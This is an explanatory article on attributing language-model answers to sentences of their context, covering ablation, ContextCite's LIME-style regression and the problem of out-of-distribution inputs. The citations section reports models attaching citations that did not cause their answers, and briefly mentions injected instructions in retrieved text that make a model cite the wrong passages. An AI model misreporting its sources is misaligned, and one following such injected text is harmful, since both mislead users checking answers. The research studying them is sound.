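# Measuring how much each sentence of a prompt matters to a language model: ablation, LIME-style estimates and gradients

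## What does it mean for a sentence in a prompt to be important to an answer?

Context attribution is the task of finding which parts of a language model's input led it to produce a particular answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name, though machine learning researchers had been tracing predictions back to inputs for years before that. The task has become more important because prompts now often contain more than a question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an assistant first retrieves documents, such as news articles or a company's files, and places them beside the question. The model may then answer from several hundred sentences, and someone who doubts the answer wants to know which of them to read.

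Ablation methods remove sentences and measure how the answer changes. LIME-style methods, which adapt a 2016 technique for explaining classifiers, remove many random subsets of sentences and fit a simple model, called the surrogate, to the results. Gradient methods leave the text unchanged and use derivatives to estimate how sensitive the answer is to each piece of the text. All three need a number to represent the answer, usually its probability.

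### The probability of a fixed response

Language models operate on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any sequence of tokens the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Write C for the context (the documents, search results or earlier turns that accompany the question), Q for the question, and R for the response, with tokens r1 to rn. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on everything before it:

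p(R | C, Q) = p(r1 | C, Q) × p(r2 | C, Q, r1) × … × p(rn | C, Q, r1, …, rn−1)

Generating a response takes one step per token, but scoring a finished one takes a single forward pass, or one run of the model over a text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes joining the prompt and the old response into one text, running the model on it, and reading off the probability of the actual token at each position. This is called teacher forcing. It allows one to change the context, keep R the same, and recompute R's probability without generating anything.

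Take a context of four invented sentences:

- s1: The Harlow footbridge opened in 1931.
- s2: The council planned to replace it in 1974 but ran out of money.
- s3: A flood damaged the deck in 1982.
- s4: A market fills the square beside it on Saturdays.

The question is when the town replaced the footbridge, and the model responds, wrongly, that the town replaced it in 1974. Each sentence here is a unit, meaning a piece of context that gets one score. A mask v is a list of ones and zeros, one per unit, in which 1 means kept and 0 means removed. The mask (1,1,1,1) is the full context and (1,0,1,1) is the context without s2. With d units there are 2^d possible masks, so 16 in this case. The question stays in place throughout. Two functions of the mask carry most of the mathematics:

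- f(v) is the probability of the response R given the context that v leaves standing.
- g(v) = log( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ) is the log-odds of the same response, also called the logit.

Suppose f is 0.60 for the full context and 0.02 without s2. Removing s2 then lowers the log-odds (natural logarithm) from 0.41 to −3.89. If removing s4 only lowers f to 0.59, the log-odds barely change. In this made-up example, s2 is important to the answer and s4 is not.

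A probability must lie between 0 and 1, but a linear model's predictions can fall outside that range. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore fit their surrogate to the log-odds, g, which can take any value. Other methods use the log-probability, log f, including the common version of leave-one-out, which measures how much log f drops when one unit is removed. The choice hardly matters for a long response. A hundred tokens with probability 0.9 each give an f of about 1 in 38,000, so 1 − f is almost 1 and the log-odds almost equal log f. The choice matters more for a short, confident answer, where a fall in f from 0.99 to 0.90 lowers the log-probability by 0.10 but the log-odds by 2.4.

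Because the response is fixed, f(v) is the probability of one exact wording, and Rezaee and colleagues point out that this makes it sensitive to paraphrase. If removing a sentence leads the model to make the same claim in other words, the probability of the original wording drops sharply even though the substance of the answer has not changed.

Often a response has several sentences and only one is in doubt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that one by keeping the earlier part of the response in the model's input and computing only the probability of the tokens in the chosen statement, ri to rj, given C, Q and r1 to ri−1. The log-probabilities of successive statements add up to the log-probability of the full response, because the full response's probability is the product of these conditional probabilities. Keeping the earlier text in the input slightly changes what the score measures.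 If an earlier sentence of the response already contains "1974", the model can copy the date from there into a later one, and s2 may get a low score for the later sentence even though the date first entered the response through s2.

### Causing an answer and supporting it

In the footbridge example, s2 caused the answer but does not support it. A careful reader of s2 learns that the replacement never happened.

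*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corroborative attributions, which name sources that support a statement, from contributive attributions, which name sources that led the model to produce it. The paper focuses on training data for the contributive kind and leaves text in the prompt to an appendix. Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended the term to the context. Whether a source corroborates a statement depends only on the source and the statement, regardless of which model or person wrote it. Whether a source contributed also depends on the particular model and run, so comparing the two texts is not enough to establish it.

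No sentence in the context supports the footbridge answer, so a purely corroborative method returns nothing for it. A contributive method returns s2, which lets the reader see the mistake immediately. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reasoned that a statement is less likely to be accurate if the units that caused it do not also support it. They report that showing a model those units greatly improved its ability to check its own statements.

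A sentence can also support an answer that does not depend on it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany, where one of the documents contains that fact. The document supports the answer, but the model very probably learned the fact in training, and if so, deleting the document would change little. A low contributive score therefore means that this response, in this context, did not depend on the sentence, which may still be relevant and true.

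### Citations that the model writes itself

Users can ask a model to cite its sources, and many RAG systems print a numbered citation after each sentence. The model generates these citations by the same next-token process as the rest of the response, and nothing in that process guarantees that a citation points to the passage that influenced the sentence.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They call it "post-rationalization" when the model already has an answer and attaches a document that happens to match. To look for this, they ran Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give grounded answers, on real user questions with five retrieved documents each. They took short phrases that the model had cited, typically two to four tokens long, appended them to other documents,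 and ran the model again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the phrase was added to a random document, and in 57% when it was added to one the model had marked as relevant but had not cited.

That second number is probably too high to generalise from. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control run without the planted words. They also included reruns in which the old phrase did not reappear, which the original study had excluded. When four words were planted in a retrieved but uncited passage, 9.1% to 14.8% of citations moved on three datasets built from Wikipedia, and 2.9% moved on one built from web pages. In one case the model had named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After the planting, it gave the same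 answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Other groups had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and these agents did about as badly as the model itself.

Even the lower figures rule out treating citations as measurements of influence. But they don't show that the originally cited passage had no influence, because neither experiment removed that passage and recomputed the probability of the answer, which is the test that contributive attribution requires. A model could well draw its answer from the Ledger article and still print the wrong citation number after the answer.

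Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, removed documents one at a time. In their worked example, a question about whether two film directors shared a nationality, one cited document had only weak influence on the output, while seven uncited ones shifted it. The count of seven means little, because their rule normally sets the threshold for "influential" at the median score within each example, which by design flags about half of the documents. It is more informative that a cited document scored below that threshold.

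Attackers can also manipulate citations. *TracLLM* (2025) includes attacks in which instructions hidden in a retrieved text make the model cite the wrong passages. Under such an attack, the model's own citations are an especially unreliable way to find the malicious document.

### Why the sentence is the usual unit

Mathematically, a unit can be any subset of the context's tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention documents, paragraphs and single words as alternatives but use sentences for most of their work. Rezaee and colleagues argue for sentences on linguistic grounds: a sentence is the "smallest complete proposition", whereas a lone token is ambiguous, and deleting scattered tokens breaks the syntax. The model's response to broken text may reveal more about how it handles garbled input than about which facts it used.

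Measuring sentences also takes fewer runs of the model than measuring tokens. One worked example in *ContextCite* has a context of 98 sentences, so removing them one at a time takes 98 altered runs. At roughly twenty tokens a sentence, removing tokens one at a time would take nearly 2,000.

A sentence is less self-contained than the argument from propositions suggests. In the footbridge context, "it" in s2 has no referent without s1, so a mask that removes s1 also makes s2 unclear.

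Scoring larger units takes fewer runs but gives a less precise result, since a paragraph's score doesn't show which of its claims influenced the answer. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) found that on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from more than one document, a paragraph's score correlates at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. So at least on that kind of material, scoring whole paragraphs doesn't distort the total influence very much.

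Scoring smaller units can reveal details that a sentence score misses. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, present a news summary in which the word "motorway" traces back to "M54", the name of a road in the article. They consider tokens often too fine a unit, so they score the sentences first, split only the few that matter into phrases or words, and score again. Users can also exclude parts of the prompt from scoring, such as the question or fixed template wording.

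### What the user can see of the model

The available methods depend on how much of the model can be inspected. Rezaee and colleagues distinguish black-box, gray-box and white-box access, which correspond to the three rows below.

| Access | What one can measure | Methods it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | How far newly generated text resembles the original response | Ablation and LIME-style methods, with a similarity score in place of f(v) |
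| Output probabilities | f(v) and g(v) for the fixed response | Ablation and LIME-style methods in their standard form |
| Full internals | f(v), g(v), gradients and attention weights | Ablation, LIME-style, gradient and attention methods |

If only the model's text is available, each mask requires generating a new answer and converting it into a number, using a function that Monteiro Paes and colleagues call a scalarizer. Their scalarizers include the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings of the original and new answers, BERTScore (which matches the tokens of the two answers by meaning), and the log-odds, according to a separate model, that one answer entails the other. Some of these produced attributions close to those from the model's own log-probabilities, depending on the model and the task. They also handle paraphrase better than f(v) does.

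Comparing generated text misses changes in confidence that leave the wording the same. Suppose the answer is a single token and removing a sentence lowers its probability from 0.98 to 0.60. The log-odds fall by 3.5, but a program that always picks the most likely token still prints the same answer, so the sentence scores zero. Faizan and Alharthi's software did not expose token probabilities, so they compared word overlap instead. They acknowledge that although a changed answer is evidence that a sentence had influence, an unchanged answer is not evidence that it had none.

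Measuring importance with output probabilities requires access to the probabilities of text that the user supplies. An interface that lists only the few most likely tokens at each step may not be enough, because the original token can drop off the list after an ablation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume access to the scores for the entire vocabulary.

Gradient methods also need the model's weights, because they take the derivative of the response's probability with respect to each context token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the model. Researchers therefore can't apply them to a proprietary model available only through an interface, unless they use an open model as a substitute.

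## How does leave-one-out ablation score a sentence, and what counts as removing it?

Leave-one-out ablation scores a sentence by deleting it and measuring how much less probable the old response becomes. The model first runs over the full context, the question and the response, which gives log p(R | C, Q). Then one deletes sentence si, leaves the question and the response as they were, and runs the model again. The leave-one-out score is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

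score(si) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without si, Q)

The procedure then restores si, removes the next sentence, and continues through the context, for a total of d + 1 forward passes. It involves no randomness, so running it twice gives the same scores apart from rounding error.

### Reading the score

Suppose that deleting a sentence lowers the probability of the response from 0.8 to 0.1. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.22 and −2.30, so the score is the difference, 2.08 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Raising e to the power of the score gives the ratio of the two probabilities. Here e^2.08 is about 8, so the response is eight times as probable with the sentence as without it. The score depends only on this ratio, so a fall from 0.008 to 0.001 also scores 2.08. This is convenient for long responses, whose probabilities are always tiny.

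The log-probability of the response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the score also splits into one drop per token. For the footbridge answer, nearly all of the drop from deleting s2 would probably come from "1974", and very little from "the town replaced".

A sentence's score is negative if its presence makes the response less likely. In the footbridge context, s3 reports flood damage to the deck in 1982, which hints that the old bridge was still standing eight years after its supposed replacement. If deleting s3 raises the probability of the "1974" answer from 0.60 to 0.72, then s3 scores −0.18. Someone checking a wrong answer may care about such a sentence as much as about the top-scoring one, because it is evidence in the context that the model underweighted.

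Negative scores are limited, though, while positive scores are not. A probability can't rise above 1, so if the response has probability 0.8 under the full prompt, no deletion can score below about −0.22, however much the sentence lowered the response's probability. Log-odds scores have no limit in either direction, and a rise from 0.8 to 0.99 scores −3.2.

Leave-one-out scores have no natural cut-off for importance, so Liu and colleagues compare the scores within one context. They run an outlier test (the generalized extreme Studentized deviate test) and count a unit as highly contributive only if its score is far above the rest. This suits question answering and summarisation, where a few units usually have most of the influence. A score near zero is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that the sentence has little influence or that another sentence repeats the same fact.

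Li, Monroe and Jurafsky proposed this idea in 2016 for neural networks that process language, calling it representation erasure. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, describe the basic operation as setting one token's representation to zero and recording how much the output changes. Researchers who study training data similarly ask how a model would change if one example had been missing from the training set. Context attribution also measures the change in output, but it removes sentences from the text instead of erasing vectors inside the network.

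### Measuring more than the old response

The log-probability of R covers only the tokens the model produced. A contrastive score fits better when the question is why the model gave one answer rather than another. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, following Yin and Neubig (2022), compute the erasure score for the chosen answer and subtract the erasure score for a specific alternative, the foil. If deleting s2 lowers the probability of "1974" from 0.60 to 0.02 and raises that of "1982" from 0.10 to 0.50, the ordinary scores are 3.4 and −1.6, and the contrastive score is 5.0. A sentence that makes both dates more likely by the same factor, perhaps by establishing that the passage is about a bridge, gets a contrastive score of zero.

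One can also drop the focus on particular answers and compare everything the model might have written next. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, do this with a method they call ARC-JSD. At each position in the response, ARC-JSD takes the model's probabilities for every possible next token, once with the full context and once without si. It measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions and adds up the results over the response. For distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, the divergence is

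JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where KL(P, M) = Σ P log(P/M)

and the last sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and at most 1 bit when they don't overlap at all. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a small model answers "A mosquito has two wings" from an encyclopedia passage, and when they delete the sentence that mentions a pair of wings, the divergence is largest at the word "two".

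If deleting a sentence lowers one token's probability from nearly 1 to one in a million, that token alone adds about 14 nats to the leave-one-out score and can outweigh the rest of the response. ARC-JSD limits that token's contribution to 1 bit. Li and colleagues reject plain KL divergence between the two distributions because it becomes very large when the ablated run gives almost no probability to a token that the full run favoured.

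ARC-JSD doesn't show whether a sentence made the answer more or less likely. Suppose only two tokens are possible at a position, and removing a sentence lowers the chosen token's probability from 0.8 to 0.1. The divergence is 0.40 bits. It is also 0.40 bits if the removal raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.8, whereas the leave-one-out scores for the two cases are 2.08 and −2.08. A sentence that made the answer less likely can therefore rank as high as the one that produced it, and a user has to check the log-probability as well to distinguish them.

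Li and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked sentence matched the one that human annotators had marked as containing the answer. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions with about 94 context sentences each, they report an average accuracy gain of roughly 10.7% over three kinds of baseline, including Cohen-Wang and colleagues' surrogate model. The gain may not come from the divergence itself, because the baselines also differ in how they remove text or whether they remove it at all. Li and colleagues also compared the Jensen-Shannon divergence directly with four other distances between distributions and found that it gave the best accuracy for the computation used. The annotations mark the sentence that supports the answer, which may not have influenced the model. If the model answered from memory, a method that correctly reported no influence would be marked wrong.

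If every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, about the median noise level, their rule is to report that the model used no passage rather than name the highest-scoring one. The rule is sensible as a warning, but duplicated evidence can trigger it too.

### When only the text is visible

If the model's probabilities aren't available, we can estimate them by sampling. We run the model n times with the full context and n times without si. The score is the share of runs that give answer A with the full context minus the share that give A without si. This requires a way to decide when two answers are the same, which is easy for a date or a multiple-choice letter but hard for an essay.

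The estimate is noisy. If the true share is p, a share estimated from n samples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the difference between two such shares has a standard error √2 times as large. For p = 0.7 and n = 10, the standard error of the difference is 0.20. Removing a sentence that has no effect will then appear to lower the share by 0.3 or more about one time in nine, so in a context of 50 irrelevant sentences, five or six would look moderately important. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 requires 168 samples with the sentence and 168 without it.

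Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, faced this problem when they needed many thousands of such scores as training data. They worked mainly with OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Sampling makes sense for such a model even when its probabilities are available, because the old reasoning text would remain in the fixed response and could hand the model the deleted facts. They ran it ten times on each original prompt and ten times on each version with one segment removed, and extracted the final answers. They kept only prompts for which the same answer A appeared in at least 70% of the original runs, and labelled each segment s with

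label(s) = (c_orig − c_−s) / c_orig, clipped to lie between 0 and 1

where c_orig is the share of original runs that gave A and c_−s the share without the segment. A label of 1 means that the answer disappears when the segment does.

The 70% filter removes prompts on which the model was mostly guessing, but some noise remains, and clipping adds a bias. If a prompt with a true share of exactly 0.7 passes the filter, binomial arithmetic gives a segment with no effect an average label of about 0.14. This is because clipping turns chance increases into zeros but keeps chance decreases, and because a borderline prompt passes only when its original runs happen to agree more than usual. All segments of a prompt share the same ten original runs, so an unusually high c_orig inflates all their labels together. This distorts comparisons between prompts more than the ranking within a prompt. There is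 no such inflation when the model always gives the same answer. Clipping also gives a segment that made the answer less likely the same label as an irrelevant one.

Rare behaviours need far more samples. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, look for the parts of a prompt that lead to outputs with some property, such as toxicity or negative sentiment, which a separate classifier detects. They begin by masking each part in turn. In their introductory example, they ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times on GPT-2. Removing "horrible" raised the average sentiment of the stories from below zero to above it, though many stories were still negative. They took 10 samples per prompt for political leaning and sentiment but 100 for toxicity. If 4% of outputs are toxic, ten samples contain no toxic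 output about two times out of three, so even a deletion that changes nothing would usually seem to have removed the toxicity. With 100 samples, the chance of seeing no toxic output is below 2%.

Open-ended text has no single answer to count, so *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) compares collections of outputs. Its method, distribution-based sensitivity analysis, replaces one token with another that has a similar embedding, then samples several outputs from the original prompt and several from the altered one. It embeds each output and computes the similarity of every pair. Pairs from the original prompt show how much outputs vary by chance, and pairs with one output from each prompt show whether the replacement adds to that variation. The method summarises the difference as an energy distance, which compares the average distance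 between the two collections with the average distance within each, and attaches a p-value.

Rauba and colleagues show legal-advice prompts in which the model's output depends on the alleged crime, as it should, and one in which it depends on the person's name, which should be irrelevant. They present these as illustrations and argue that the task doesn't lend itself to benchmarks. The method's p-values are more useful for ranking tokens than as formal tests. A prompt of 200 tokens, tested at the 5% level, will produce about ten false alarms, and the method averages p-values over several neighbours, which doesn't in general yield a valid p-value.

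Replacing a word with a near-synonym also measures something different from deleting it. The score may be small because the near-synonym gives the model the same information, even when the model relies on that information completely.

### What takes the sentence's place

Researchers have removed text in at least four ways, and each tests a different counterfactual. The table shows each one applied to s2, the sentence about the council's abandoned plan of 1974.

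| Operation | What stands where s2 stood | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing: s3 follows s1 directly | What would the model answer if the context had never included s2? |
| Placeholder | "____" | What would it answer if it received a sign that something was there, but not the content? |
| Attention masking | The tokens of s2, with attention to them switched off | What would it compute if no information could flow out of s2? |
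| Replacement | "The council repainted it in 1990." | What would it answer if the sentence had said this instead? |

Deletion usually measures what people want to know, because a retrieval system could easily have returned a document without that sentence, and the model would then have received exactly the shortened text. But deletion also moves every later token forward, so s3 and s4 change position, and phrases such as "the third point above" may refer to the wrong thing. It can also break references. Without s1, the "it" in s2 has nothing to refer to, so the score of s1 includes the damage to s2.

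Replacing a sentence with a placeholder leaves a visible gap. Goethals and colleagues use underscores in most of their experiments because underscores, unlike simple deletion, indicate to the model that some input is present but hidden. They obtained comparable results with dedicated masking tokens. However, a blank is itself unusual input. A model may continue the text as if it were a fill-in-the-blank exercise, or infer the missing content from its surroundings, and then the score reflects what the sentence added beyond what the model inferred.

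Attention masking removes s2 inside the model. A transformer builds each token's representation from those of other tokens, in proportions called attention weights, and masking sets the weights on s2's tokens to zero. The other sentences keep their positions. The mask has to apply to all tokens outside s2, because if it applied only to the response tokens, the representations of s3 and s4 would still contain information from s2, which could then reach the response. Masking requires access to the model's internals, and it leaves a gap in the sequence of positions that the model may never have encountered in training.

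A fluent replacement keeps the text natural and roughly the same length, but it adds new content. If s2 becomes "The council repainted it in 1990", the probability of the "1974" answer will fall partly because 1974 is gone and partly because 1990 is now another possible answer, so the score compares two sentences. One remedy, called marginalisation, is to average the model's predictions over many possible replacements, weighted by how plausible each one is.

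Deleting a phrase can show that it matters, but replacing it with a well-chosen alternative can also show what the model takes from it. Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis*, use a medical exam question about a pregnant woman with a urinary infection, for whom the right drug is nitrofurantoin. Removing phrases from the question showed that "at 22 weeks gestation" had a noticeable positive influence on GPT-3.5's correct answer, but not whether the model used the number. They then changed it to 38 weeks, when the drug is no longer appropriate. The model recommended nitrofurantoin in less than half of the samples for most versions of the prompt, but in more than half for some.

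### The out-of-distribution objection

All four operations can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data, which machine learning researchers call out-of-distribution input. A common objection to ablation is that one then can't tell whether the model's confidence fell because information was missing or because the input was unusual. Hase, Xie and Bansal called this argument too weak in their 2021 paper *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They replied that for a particular trained model, it is clear that changing the input caused the prediction to change, and that a model trained on such inputs would be a different model.

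Hase and colleagues' own objection is that the scores can differ in meaning from what people take them to mean. A reader told that a word was important expects the score to reflect what the model learned from its training data about that word as evidence. But on inputs unlike the training data, the prediction depends heavily on things nobody intended to measure, such as the random numbers that set the model's initial weights. They borrow the term "socially misaligned" for an explanation that conveys a different kind of information than its readers expect.

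They illustrate this with a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. A word's score is the model's original prediction minus its prediction when a special mask token replaces the word. Every ablated input is therefore the same lone mask token, which the model never saw while learning the task. Each word's score depends partly on the prediction for that token, which the training data did nothing to determine.

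To test how much the choice of operation matters, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of two small text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, with different random seeds. The tasks were SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and SST-2 (whether a film review is positive). They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Every operation removed the same tokens, so they attributed any difference in accuracy to how unusual the resulting input was for the model. Attention masking and the mask token gave the best accuracy. Deletion trailed attention masking by up to 4.7 percentage points for RoBERTa on SST-2, and replacing embeddings with zeros trailed the mask token by up to 10.5 points for BERT, also on SST-2. Marginalisation was often more than 10 points behind the best method, which is surprising because it is designed to keep text natural. Its plausible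 substitutes may have pointed to the wrong label.

Their solution is to train the model on ablated inputs as well. They added to each training batch a copy of every example with most of its tokens removed and its label unchanged. This raised accuracy on ablated text by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between ablation operations, but it lowered accuracy on normal text by 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets. It also reduced the measured effect of ablation on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages. They searched at random for the tokens whose removal most reduced the model's confidence, and the best sets they found lowered it by an average of 55.8 points in ordinary models and 31.6 points in the retrained ones. The retrained classifiers are different models, so unfamiliar input may not explain the whole difference, but the result suggests that a good part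 of the effect in ordinary models arises because they weren't trained on text with missing tokens.

Retraining is seldom an option for someone who wants to explain a large deployed model's answer. The ranking of operations may also not carry over to models that generate text. BERT and RoBERTa were trained to fill in mask tokens, but models that generate text are trained to predict the next token, usually on data that contains no mask tokens.

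Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested this on Gemma-2b, a small generative model from Google, and proposed a more natural way to change the input. They trained three other language models as editors, which take a text with some tokens masked and a target label, and fill the gaps so that the text fits the label. For training, they masked 5% to 50% of the tokens in ordinary texts and taught each editor to recover the original from the masked text and its true label. To evaluate a scoring method, they masked the 10% of tokens it ranked highest, had an editor rewrite them to fit the model's second choice of label, and checked whether the prediction flipped. If it didn't, they masked another 10%, up to half of the text. A method does better the fewer changes it needs to flip the prediction.

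They also measured how unlikely each kind of altered text was under the model. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the negative log-likelihood of 200 original film-review sentences, so about 1% of untouched sentences would exceed it. The table gives the percentage of altered sentences above the threshold, averaged over five levels of replacement from 10% to 50%. The ranges cover three methods of choosing the tokens and, in the first row, the three editors.

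| How the tokens were replaced | Instruction-tuned Gemma | Gemma fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by an editor | 1.3 to 10.9 | 0.4 to 2.0 |
| Deleted | 19.9 to 81.4 | 0.3 to 2.3 |
| Attention switched off | 62.6 to 80.9 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Mask token | 93.3 to 98.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| "Unknown" token | 97.3 to 99.8 | 0.6 to 1.8 |

For the instruction-tuned model, which resembles the assistants people use, the mask token is among the worst choices, although Hase and colleagues had recommended it for BERT. Deletion is better but far from harmless. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude from the fine-tuned model's low figures that fine-tuning makes a model more resilient to corrupted input. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning made the model worse at distinguishing normal text from corrupted text, in which case its likelihoods can no longer be used to detect the corruption.

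Erasure scores held up reasonably well when the editors supplied natural text. For the fine-tuned model on film reviews, the editors had to change 33% to 37% of tokens to flip the answer when they followed the erasure ranking, and 44% to 46% when they followed a random one. The gap was smaller for the instruction-tuned model, at about 41% against 45%. But an editor is not a neutral way to remove text, because it writes new text meant to change the answer. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that it may exploit shortcuts in the model, that generating long replacements takes a lot of computation, and that they tested the approach only on classification.

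### Does deleting whole sentences avoid the problem?

Defenders of sentence-level ablation can reply that these experiments removed scattered tokens, whereas a text missing one sentence is usually still a normal text. They are right about the grammar. Cheng and colleagues studied a harder case, cutting phrases from the middle of sentences. They used each sentence's syntactic structure to decide which words to remove together, so that cutting "in the neck" doesn't leave a stray "in". For 5,000 sentences from medicine, law, finance, textbooks and news, an automatic checker found no new errors in 97.2% of the shortened versions on average. Deleting a whole sentence doesn't change the inside of any other sentence, so it should preserve grammar at least as well.

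Deleting one sentence can also remove less text. Hase and colleagues removed at least a fifth of the tokens, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh at least a tenth, while deleting one sentence in MuSiQue removes about 1% of the context. This advantage shrinks in shorter contexts. In the TyDi QA passages that Li and colleagues also used, the average context has fewer than five sentences, so each deletion removes about a fifth of it.

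Deleting a sentence can leave a later pronoun without a referent, which a grammar checker doesn't notice. Suppose that deleting s1, which says that the Harlow footbridge opened in 1931, lowers the probability of the "1974" answer from 0.60 to 0.35. That gives s1 a score of 0.54, even though s1 doesn't mention the bridge's replacement. To find out why, one can replace s1 with a bland sentence, such as "The Harlow footbridge crosses the river." If the probability returns to 0.58, s1 mattered mainly because it identified what "it" referred to, and the opening date had little effect. This test takes one extra run per sentence, so it is practical for the few sentences that score highly.

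Removing a necessary fact can also leave a fluent prompt whose question can't be answered. Two of the datasets that Levy and colleagues chose include a valid answer for such cases. In FEVEROUS, which asks whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, "not enough info" is one of the three possible verdicts, and in TreeCut, a set of mathematical word problems, "unknown" is a valid answer. The model can therefore treat the shortened prompt as an ordinary case. If a prompt requires a name or a number, the model may guess, and the score then partly reflects how it guesses.

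So the out-of-distribution objection is weak when the removed sentence is self-contained and the context is long, and much stronger when other sentences depend on the removed one or the context is short. A user can check a particular case with Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's likelihood test, which tests whether the shortened context is less probable than nearly all intact contexts of the same kind. Another check is to score plainly irrelevant sentences. Deleting s4, about the Saturday market, should change nothing, so if it shifts the log-probability by 0.3, a score of 0.3 for another sentence in the same context is very little evidence that the sentence matters.

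## How do LIME-style methods get scores from random deletions?

LIME-style methods remove many randomly chosen sentences in each run and use regression to separate their effects. Suppose a context has 50 sentences, and in each run a coin flip decides whether each sentence stays. Over 500 runs, s2 will be present in about 250 and absent from about 250. The other 49 sentences will be about equally common in both groups, so their effects roughly cancel when we subtract the average log-odds without s2 from the average with it. The difference estimates the effect of s2, and the same 500 runs give an estimate for every other sentence.

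Reusing the runs helps most when each measurement is noisy. With ten sampled answers per prompt and a true share of 0.7, a leave-one-out score has a standard error of 0.20, and scoring 50 sentences takes 510 answers. A regression on 510 random masks, with one answer sampled from each, uses the same number of answers and gives every sentence's score a standard error of about 0.05. The two scores measure different effects, because leave-one-out removes a sentence from an otherwise complete context, while this regression averages over contexts that lack about half of the other sentences.

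### A linear model fitted around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to explain single predictions of classifiers. Their units were words for texts and patches of similar pixels for images. For each of n random masks v1 to vn, LIME runs the classifier on what is left of the input and records the output yi, usually the probability of the class in question. It then fits a linear surrogate

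h(v) = b + w1v1 + … + wdvd

where v1 to vd are now the entries of a single mask. The fit chooses b and the weights w to minimise

Σ π(vi) × (yi − h(vi))²

with a limit of K non-zero weights. The sum runs over the n masks, and π is the kernel, which makes masks close to the original input count for more:

π(v) = exp( −D(v)² / σ² )

Here D(v) is the distance between the masked input and the original, and σ, the kernel width, determines how quickly a sample's weight falls with distance. The linear model's weights w are the scores. The name includes "local" because a linear model can describe a classifier well for inputs similar to the original, even though the classifier may behave in a complicated way overall.

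LASSO is a form of regression that penalises the total absolute size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. Ribeiro and colleagues use it to select K units because trying every possible set of K units would take too long. They then refit the weights of the selected units by ordinary least squares.

In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier that separates posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right on 94% of test posts. LIME gave high weights to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned from the message headers, which was not apparent from its accuracy.

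Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, proved that LIME gives sensible scores for models simple enough to work out the right answer by hand. For a linear model, a word's score is close to the model's coefficient for that word multiplied by the word's weight in the document. They also showed that if a model's output is the sum of two functions, each word's score is the sum of its scores for the two. So if the target is a log-probability, a sentence's scores for two successive statements add up to its score for both together. The scores add up only approximately once LASSO sets some weights to zero.

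### The ContextCite algorithm

Cohen-Wang and colleagues adapted the approach to language models in ContextCite, with sentences as units and the probability of a fixed response in place of a class probability. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a mask v uniformly from {0,1}^d, so that each sentence stays with probability ½, independently of the others.
2. Delete the sentences marked 0, run the model over the shortened context, the question and the old response, and compute the log-odds g(v).
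3. Repeat the first two steps n times.
4. Fit b and w by LASSO, which means minimising (1/2n) Σ (g(vi) − b − w·vi)² + λ Σ |wj|.
5. Report the weights w as the scores.

A weight of 2 means that including the sentence adds about 2 to the log-odds of the response, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept λ at 0.01 throughout. The method uses no kernel, so every mask counts equally.

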